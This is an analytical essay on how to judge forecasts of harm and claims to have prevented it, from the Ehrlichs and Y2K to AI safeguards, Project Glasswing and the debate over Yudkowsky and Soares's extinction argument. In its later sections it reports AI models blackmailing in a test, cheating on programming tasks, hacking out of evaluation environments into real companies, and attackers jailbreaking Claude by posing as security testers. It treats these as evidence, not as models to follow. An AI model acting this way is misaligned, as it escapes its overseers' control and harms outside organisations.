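Some forecasters say that the harm they predicted did not happen because people acted on their warning. Anne Ehrlich made such a claim in a Publishers Weekly interview about *The Dominant Animal*, the Ehrlichs' 2008 book. She said they had predicted that the population would double by 2003, and that it had not, "I think in part because of the impact of our book". In their 2009 article the Ehrlichs suggested that *The Population Bomb* may have helped to lower birth rates in the United States, and described its central goal as "partially achieved".

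These claims are about births, but the failed forecast was about famine. The book's prologue also said people would starve "in spite of any crash programs", which ruled out prevention. It said growing more food could save many lives, but only as a reprieve. If a programme did prevent the famines, that might show that the book did some good, but the forecast would still be wrong because it said no programme could prevent them.

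The Ehrlichs credited the absence of the famines mostly to the Green Revolution, which they called the central factor in 2009. Paul Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly that advances in farming had been "more successful than we expected". Lower birth rates could hardly have prevented a famine in the 1970s, because the adults whom the Ehrlichs expected to starve were already alive, and a child who would otherwise have been born in 1972 would have been only seven at the end of the decade. World population still doubled, reaching 7 billion around 2011, only about eight years later than predicted.

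### Four checks on a prevention claim

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst, the owners reinforce it, and it holds. Perhaps the work saved the dam, or perhaps it was never going to burst. It was almost certain to hold in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and its survival favours neither explanation. The engineer also can't lose, because a burst dam would have proved the warning right and a sound one proves that people listened. (Forecasts that change their own outcome are awkward to score for the same reason.)

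The most useful evidence for separating a successful warning from a false alarm is a comparable group that did without the measure. Birth rates dropped steeply in the United States, but also in West Germany and other rich countries where the Ehrlichs had much less influence. Most of the American fall also came before the Ehrlichs published The Population Bomb in 1968. American women were having about 3.7 children each in 1957, about 2.5 in 1968 and about 1.7 by 1976.

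A claim that a measure prevented harm is also more credible if somebody can trace each step from the measure to the averted harm. Some Americans probably had fewer children because of the book, but the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 and abortion became legal nationwide in 1973, and nobody has separated the book's effect from theirs.

The measure must also have been large enough to prevent the harm. Americans had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 120 million babies born worldwide in 1970. If they had stopped having children, world births would have fallen by about 3 percent.

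Finally, a prevention claim is more believable if its author predicted beforehand how large the effect would be and when it would occur, because it is easy to find a cause after a decade passes without the predicted harm. The Ehrlichs had instead predicted that no programme would be enough to prevent the harm.

### The Y2K bug

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. Programmers had worked on the problem for more than a decade before most of the public noticed it. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether there would have been a disaster without the repairs.

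The programmers who fixed the Y2K bug could show the effect of their work more clearly than almost anyone else who claims to have prevented harm. They could set a computer's clock forward, watch the program fail, correct it and run it again. A few faults they missed also show what the bug could do. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave 154 of them incorrect estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. Nobody found the error until May 2000.

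Comparing countries gives less support to the claim that Y2K preparations prevented serious harm. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, and they had no serious disruption either. Many American schools and small businesses had also done little and came through without much trouble. The research firm Gartner had predicted that companies in the least prepared countries would suffer important failures far more often than those in the best prepared, but this difference did not appear.

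Countries that prepared little are an imperfect comparison, though, because some relied less on computers. All of them could also buy software that American companies had already corrected and copy repairs that had worked elsewhere, and the United States worked with Russia to make sure that neither country's missile-warning system would malfunction. Even so, if the Y2K bug could have brought down power grids and banks, it should have done so in some of the least prepared countries. The repairs prevented a great many faults, but most would probably have been local and fixable within days.

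### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

Hardly anyone claims that OpenAI averted a disaster by withholding GPT-2 for nine months. Miles Brundage defended the decision as sensible, which is a different claim. Two students provided a comparison when they put a model of the same size online more than two months before OpenAI did, without OpenAI's detection program or research partners. No wave of fake news followed, but ten weeks is a short test, and some other groups had followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI noted in its August 2019 update that Hugging Face had decided against releasing the large model, and that the Israeli firm AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its own text generator. If OpenAI's caution spread to its competitors, comparing OpenAI with them will understate the effect of that caution.

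The warnings about the 2024 elections were much more prominent. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation, which it expected AI to make worse, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to work on detecting and labelling deceptive AI content about elections and to respond when it spread.

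After the elections, the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes worldwide and judged that half, including some campaign material and satire, were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that the makers of the deceptive ones could have achieved much the same effect cheaply without AI, for example by relabelling an old video.

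OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote, and Meta's image generator refused 590,000. These refusals can be traced, but they are only the first step in showing that the measures prevented harm. Most of the people who asked probably wanted a joke, and a determined propagandist could use another tool. From August 2024, X users could make pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris with the site's chatbot, Grok, which had few restrictions. They made a great many, most of them obvious jokes.

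So, as far as anyone can tell, the refusals did little to prevent a deepfake crisis. The accord might still have helped in other ways, such as getting companies to share information about influence campaigns, but the signatories never stated how many deepfakes they expected without it. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that easily made lies were already plentiful, so there was little unmet demand for ones that took more work. This seems better to me than the prevention claim because it also covers the places where safeguards were missing.

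### What AI laboratories say they have prevented

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards against biological weapons to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make one. OpenAI took a similar step in July. Both companies presented the safeguards as a precaution, and neither claimed to have stopped an attack.

Claims about computer attacks are more specific. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the targets. These steps can be traced, but they came after another safeguard had failed, when the attackers got Claude to help by pretending to be security testers. The ban stopped the group from using Claude, but it is unknown whether it stopped the attacks, since the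 group could have moved to another company's model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its program to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, describes a smaller case at a bank. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, and Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The criminal had already attempted the fraud, so the threat was clearly real. However, this is only one transfer, and banks also catch fraud without Mythos Preview.

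### Open-weight models as a comparison group

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can't monitor how people use it or cut off their access, and users can remove many of its safeguards. If open-weight models match the capabilities of a safeguarded model a few months later, their use gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the safeguards.

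The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses. The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

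*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that such progress leaves little point in debating whether to withhold Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so if AISI's gap held, an open-weight model with similar hacking skill was due between August and November. But a delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities, so Uren's conclusion depends on how much they fixed.

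A developer could try to make an open-weight model safer by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. Comparing versions trained with and without that material would show how much leaving it out reduced the model's hacking skill. But a lower test score would not establish that leaving it out prevented attacks, and anyone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

The evidence since these models spread is hard to interpret. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter*, reports that the number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The number that needed urgent patching, because attackers were using them or were likely to, had hardly grown. The count of published flaws rises when defenders find more of them, so it can't show by itself that the internet is becoming more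 dangerous. The speed of attacks is a better sign of danger, and the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

In six days that November, Microsoft 365 went down, American airports stopped all departures, customers of two large banks lost access to their accounts, and a classified network at the National Security Agency failed. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth warned of a "vulnpocalypse" but accepted that faulty updates probably explained most of the trouble. No company or agency called any of it an attack. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists the outages beside real breaches, including a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, without tying each one to AI. Counting the whole list as harm from unguarded AI would include problems caused by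 router upgrades. If some of the faulty updates were rushed out to fix flaws that AI had found, the protective measures themselves caused some of the disruption.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Defenders had months to prepare before the open-weight models caught up, so the early restrictions may have reduced the harm that came later. Misuse of a downloaded model is also harder to detect than misuse of Claude, because no company has a record of what users typed.

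### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave defenders about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the first public version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Any claim that withholding the model prevented harm therefore depends first on how many flaws people had fixed by then.

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but it gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the best figures from a single partner. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in version 150 of its Firefox browser. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, and it fixed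 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reported flaws to their maintainers. The May totals come from Anthropic's report and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November totals come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
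|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Less than three weeks before the public release, maintainers had patched 97 of these flaws, including 75 of the 530 serious ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) included the complaint that "almost none of them has been patched" and that something about the data seemed fishy. Anthropic had already answered this sort of criticism by pointing out that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw. It also admitted that the low number reflected a real problem. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

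Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been the scheme's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual flaws, and compared them with all 37,966 candidates. Poireault (2026) repeated that comparison in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had reported fewer than one candidate in seven. It is fair to criticize the gap between the 217 fixes in the ledger and the 629 on the dashboard. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic keeps the details of a flaw out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends, but Garrity had pointed out a similar gap in September and it remained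 in November.

Neither number appears to include what partners found and fixed in their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes exceed Garrity's total for the whole scheme. On the evidence available, Glasswing helped organisations with their own engineers much more than it helped volunteers in its first two months.

Garrity's points about severity are stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, rejected 19 of the 34 reports he had assessed by early November and confirmed six as flaws of low severity. Counting fixes without allowing for the severity of each flaw therefore overstates the danger removed.

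Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws he could credit to Anthropic, and he took this as evidence against the company's warnings. One of the two let outsiders read the database of any site running the publishing software Ghost. But one would expect few exploited flaws whether the flaws were harmless or people fixed them in time, so Anthropic cannot use the figure as proof of success either.

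The steps from scan to patch are easy to follow. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built a working attack that could forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but it is uncertain whether a criminal would have found it first. In Garrity's data, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, so other people were evidently finding the same flaws. Some would have been fixed without Anthropic, and attackers could have found some of them too.

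A flaw in PHP, the language that runs many of the world's websites, illustrates the second possibility. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that several groups found it in October with the help of an OpenAI model, and that it let an attacker take over any computer running an unpatched site. The security engineer Dan Lorenc heard that something was coming, and his team found the flaw independently that night. If defenders can rediscover a flaw in one evening, attackers probably can too, so a patch that arrives first is likely to prevent break-ins, but only on the sites that install it.

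In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and that attacks "could occur much more often" if they released them without safeguards. Anthropic's partners by then included about 150 new organisations. The prediction would be a better test if Anthropic had also stated how much less often it expected attackers to break into its partners than into similar organisations outside the scheme. Insurers and governments could still compare the two groups.

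In the same article, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop protections strong enough for a general release. That is awkward for the company's other safeguard, the filters on its public model, because it released Fable 5 a week later. It wrote in the release announcement that without safeguards the model could "cause serious damage". The work may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders had little time to check whether the filters were as strong as Anthropic had said they needed to be.

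### Harms too rare to count

Defenders of safeguards can reasonably answer the comparison with open-weight models by pointing out that the harms they fear most are rare, so a few months without any would be likely even if the safeguards were essential.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 percent a year with guarded models and 5 percent with unguarded ones. That increase would be terrible, but the chance of getting through six months without an attack would fall only from about 99.5 percent to 97.5 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. It would take about 34 years without an attack to reach a ratio of 4. The absence of an attack in the first months of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro is therefore not good evidence that safeguards against biological weapons are useless.

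The reply that a quiet year can't show safeguards are unnecessary is much weaker for common harms. Criminals attempt fraud and break into computers every day, so if unguarded models doubled the rate, investigators with good records ought to notice within months. Laboratories that give this reply also can't use a quiet year to show that their safeguards worked.

For rare harms, the better evidence comes from experiments that include a comparison group. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high. The experiment tests one step toward an attack without waiting for an attack to happen, though it doesn't show that anyone would carry out such a plan or that the plan would work.

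## Warnings of extinction that depend on a condition

Human extinction is especially hard to learn about from experience, because nobody would survive to record it. People who warn that AI could cause it usually make the warning conditional, saying that everyone will or might die if somebody builds a certain kind of system. The Ehrlichs also made a conditional warning in *The Population Bomb*, in a passage that has held up much better than the book's prologue.

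### What each condition requires

The Ehrlichs warned that the death rate will rise if the birth rate does not fall. They wrote that "there are only two kinds of solutions to the population problem": a "birth rate solution", in which people find ways to have fewer children, and a "death rate solution", in which war, famine and disease kill enough people to stop the growth.

In 1968 the world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. Ten doublings would take 350 years and produce about 3.6 trillion people, enough to make all the world's land, including Antarctica, nearly as crowded as Manhattan. Growth has to stop long before then, and only fewer births or more deaths can stop it.

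The long-run condition has not been met, because birth rates fell. By United Nations estimates, women worldwide had about five children each in 1968 and now have a little over two. A defender of the Ehrlichs could therefore argue that the warning was never tested, but only by ignoring its date, without which it gave people no reason to hurry. The Ehrlichs expected mass starvation in the 1970s. Births still outnumbered deaths by more than two to one in that decade and the population grew by about a fifth, so the condition held throughout, yet the death rate fell.

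Yudkowsky made forecasts with dates in his youth, but his best-known warning now is conditional. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any person at nearly every mental task. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they claim that if anyone builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

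Most of this condition already holds. AI companies still use the methods the book refers to, chiefly gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time until its output improves. Their understanding of AI also remains inadequate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The only unmet part is that no one has built a superintelligence. The AI of late 2026 can make discoveries in mathematics, but it is not far better than people at nearly everything.

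There is no agreed test for when an AI becomes superintelligent, which could make it hard to tell later whether the prediction has failed. If AI came to outdo people in almost every field and nobody died, Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that it was still not superintelligent enough. It would be harder for them to argue that the methods had changed, because "anything remotely like" covers a wide range of methods. The predicted harm is also unusually definite, although the sentence gives no deadline for the deaths. If people lived for decades alongside even one superintelligence built with such methods, that would refute the claim about as thoroughly as anything could.

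### Why safe AI today does not refute the book

Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its makers never trained it for, and nobody has caught one plotting of its own accord to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected this. They argue that engineers can test their ideas and correct their mistakes only until AI is able to kill everyone. After that, the same ideas have to work the first time, because an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. In their view, AI's behavior so far doesn't show that it can be trusted once it has that ability.

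People who accept the book's theory and people who reject it can therefore both expect AI to have been mostly harmless so far, so its good record does little to show who is right. Yudkowsky gave this answer before chatbots turned out to be pleasant. In his contribution to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), published seven years before ChatGPT, he imagined an AI that learns from pictures of happy, smiling people. At first the AI does make people smile, so "it looks like everything is okay" and the experiments seem to confirm the method. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiling faces.

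Critics worry about this answer because it would work equally well after five safe years or fifty. They also think Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence unevenly. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on programming tasks, and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look like what their theory predicts. But if bad behaviour makes a theory more likely, its absence has to make the theory less likely, at least a little. Yudkowsky explained this rule of probability in a 2007 essay. He and Soares can reasonably treat a blackmailing AI as strong evidence and a polite one as weak evidence, since companies train their chatbots to be polite, but they can't give the polite one no weight at all.

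In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI's assurances that it is friendly as "not very much evidence", so they give those assurances a little weight. But they don't say how many years of good behaviour, or in what sort of system, would make them noticeably less worried.

### The charge that nothing could count against it

The fullest statement of this complaint is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They acknowledge that critics think their own work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, but argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about the weaker systems that already exist. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models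 nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave well, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the problem with explaining away good behaviour by describing a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning seriously without a specific reason. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an AI's friendliness as a sign of a plot. It is a weaker reply to the book's argument, because people know from experience that hardly any coworkers are poisoners, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. A coworker also hasn't been through a training process that rewarded every appearance of generosity.

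Yudkowsky's usual defence is that an endpoint can be predictable even when the path to it is not. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. On this view, failing to foresee GPT-4 doesn't count against the theory, because the theory is about the endpoint.

The principle is sound, but the chess example works because grandmasters have beaten beginners many thousands of times. Predicting an endpoint that nobody has ever seen requires a theory that has been tested successfully elsewhere. The Ehrlichs' two solutions show how such a prediction can mislead. The Ehrlichs were right about the endpoint in the sense that population growth must stop. But they could not determine from the arithmetic whether fewer births or more deaths would stop it, because that depended on the path they thought they could ignore.

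The important question is therefore how well the evidence supports the theory behind the warning of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. In the same way, they argue, training an AI to be helpful will produce preferences that nobody intended or could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that the comparison is poor. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains little information compared with the brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent changes every parameter of the network directly, so they think it is more like the way a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

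That is a strong objection to the comparison, but it doesn't prove the opposite. Training rewards what an AI does, and an AI that cares about people may act the same as one that only wants a good score while someone is watching. Children also learn that they can ignore some rules when adults aren't around.

Barnett and colleagues similarly consider all six kinds of misbehaviour human rather than alien. An AI that imitates Hitler, for example, is copying a real person. They may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but that isn't very reassuring, because people wouldn't want to give great power to a human who blackmails others either.

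Their best argument is that AI won't jump from powerless to able to take over the world. Most technologies improve gradually, which leaves plenty of room for systems in between. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but can't conquer the world. They argue that AI systems that can resist control only some of the time will give people a chance to see what goes wrong and fix it. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them and fixing their faults.

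Defenders of the book reply that, however slow the progress, there will still be a first time that an AI could take over if it tried. That is true, but gradual progress would make that first time much more like the occasions before it. A pilot's first flight with passengers is also a single critical try, and it usually goes well because it closely resembles the training flights. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how well repairs made to one generation of AI still work on the next, which people can observe.

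Some defenders also argue that if optimists and pessimists expect the same events until superintelligence arrives, nothing seen before then can refute the optimists either. Pessimists can fairly add that they have predicted better than people who thought that human-level AI was centuries away or that AI would never act as an agent. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected slower and smoother change, spent a good deal of time looking for events before superintelligence that they would predict differently. They had trouble finding any because both tended to forecast the near future by extending existing trends.

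This reply extends the problem to other views without solving it. A theory that nobody has been able to test can justify some worry, but not near certainty. The lack of a test therefore weakens the claim in the book's title that everyone dies much more than it weakens an estimate of 10 percent. It also weakens the case of anyone who is certain that fixing faults as they appear will always be enough.

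### What early writers expected AI to get wrong

Critics often say that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI predicted AI would be unable to understand what people want, and that GPT-4 proved them wrong in 2023. Two years before the Mechanize essay, Barnett explicitly rejected this popular version of the criticism and made a more careful argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023).

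Barnett distinguished an AI that understands human values from one that people can use to look those values up. The first kind might stay silent about what is good, or lie. To build a safe system the way MIRI imagined, developers would need something like a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a trustworthy rating of how good it is. They would then need to make the AI care about that rating. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both tasks to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first to be easier than expected, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

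Yudkowsky replies that the hard part was always making AI care about people's judgements. He argues that an AI that predicts those judgements well has learned a fact about the world, as any superintelligence would, but that this does not give it the goal of following them.

The disputed text is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair wants to rescue his mother from a burning building. The device does not take instructions in English, so he sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

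In May 2024 he added a note complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay. He pointed out that its example isn't an AI, and said the essay is about how complicated the thing is that we would have to get an AI to want. He is right that the story doesn't imply that an AI would misunderstand people, because the Outcome Pump has no mind. But the note is less convincing as a denial that the essay had anything to do with specifying goals for AI. One reviewer of Barnett's article, who had shared the older view, found it implausible that the essay was not a parable about AI.

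Other early texts support both sides. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) warns that an AI trained to make people smile might "acquire a utility function" that tiny smiley faces would satisfy. The problem there is what the AI comes to want, as Yudkowsky now maintains. The title of a 2013 essay by his colleague Rob Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", is hard to reconcile with the popular version of the charge. But Barnett noticed that the genie in the essay cares too much about the goal its programmers gave it and ignores what they meant.

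In a 2017 talk that Barnett quotes, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. MIRI's technical agenda warns that an AI clever enough to work out people's goals still won't pursue them unless somebody builds it to, and it describes writing out those goals for a machine as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

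The popular version of the charge is false, and Barnett's is mostly right. MIRI's writers thought it was hard both to state what an AI should care about and to make it care, and the first task now looks easier. They expected that task to be hard because they did not think AI would understand language well until it was nearly powerful enough to take over. In 2010 somebody wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." GPT-4 could understand English sentences but was nowhere near powerful enough to take over. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability so early, and that this had changed some of their views.

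How much this should reassure anyone is disputed, and old essays can't settle the question. GPT-4 judges ordinary outcomes sensibly, but a powerful AI told to maximise GPT-4's ratings would search for extraordinary outcomes, including ones that GPT-4 rates highly by mistake. It might also try to seize control of whatever produces the ratings. Barnett thinks developers can prevent this, partly because checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. A year after his article, he regretted some careless wording and restated his main point more simply, saying that existing language models usually do what people mean instead of taking their words too literally.

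The Ehrlichs also complained that critics had misread them, but their famine forecast was not one of the scenarios they had disclaimed. Yudkowsky has the better complaint, because the prediction critics most often attribute to him is not in the texts they cite. But in these complaints, both he and the Ehrlichs answered their least careful critics and did not mention a real mistake of their own. The Ehrlichs were wrong about the famines, while Yudkowsky wrongly expected AI to master language only near the end. His mistake was much smaller, because it concerned the order in which abilities would appear, and correcting it removes one reason for expecting disaster but leaves others.

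### What Jacob Coxon wrote

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that his post received more than 100 million views, although more senior figures had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers sounded more frightened in private than in the press.

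His sentence about the end of the decade describes what other people believe, so it may still have been true even if everybody is alive in 2031. To refute it, one would have to show, by surveying the people building AI, that they do not believe this.

The available evidence partly supports Coxon. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that it could happen "in the next few years" and that senior employees tended to be the most concerned. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. None of this shows that most of the people building AI expect a real danger as early as 2030. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling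 with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's number with a 2022 survey of AI researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified a loss of control over AI. Those questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming than the comparison suggests.

Coxon himself wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, not fake. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he argued that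 preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving what AI models can do. He gave no probability of extinction, and his warning depends on companies continuing to race towards AI that improves itself.

Of these statements, only Hubinger's is a forecast with a date and a probability. Humanity's survival until 2036 would be slight evidence against it. Axios called the warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

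The science writer Philip Ball objects to that kind of deference in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October 2026. He thinks the dispute should not be about probabilities, because the AI industry has set its terms by presenting its engineers as men whose unique gifts make their inventions dangerous. He does not argue that the warnings are unfalsifiable. He is right that building a model does not make someone an authority on whether it could kill everyone, which also depends on biology, weapons and governments. But the industry did not invent the story. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Ball mentions, came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Coxon was not an obvious salesman either, since he accused his employer of recklessness about a month before it reportedly hoped to sell shares to the public.

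### Signs to look for before the end

To support his warning, Marks wrote that AI models from more than one developer had already "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies without being asked to.

METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October that an Anthropic model had acted harmfully against a real software project during one of its tests.

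People who accept the book's argument can see these incidents as early confirmation. The models did things in the outside world that their developers had not intended and would have forbidden, as one would expect if training gives AI goals that only roughly match what its makers want. The incidents are also evidence against the belief that AI would stay within the limits of its task simply because people had set them.

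On the other reading, the incidents are failures that people caught, corrected and learned from, and nobody died. PBS reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Barnett and colleagues had written months earlier that AI would pass through a stage in which it could resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that developers would use this stage to find and fix problems. The incidents fit that description well. However, people caught the attack on Hugging Face only after the agents had broken in.

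Both sides could have expected incidents like these, so the incidents are weak evidence about which side is right. Later results should be more informative. If Barnett and colleagues are right, faults that developers fix should stay fixed as models become more capable, and new faults should show up while they are still small. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, fixes that worked on weaker models should start to fail on stronger ones, and models should behave worse in situations that appear unmonitored. Neither side has said how many failures, or how many years of success, would change its mind.

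A fall in incidents would be hard to interpret, because an AI that had learned to hide its misconduct would produce the same fall. Researchers can at least plant a hidden goal in a model to check whether their methods would find it. In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it, and three succeeded.

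## Which warnings can be scored, and how

Anyone can score a forecaster who gives a date and a probability. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

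### What the Brier score measures

Suppose two people warn of the same catastrophe and it doesn't happen. If one gave it a 90 percent chance and the other 10 percent, their scores are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A critic who records only that both issued a warning will miss this difference.

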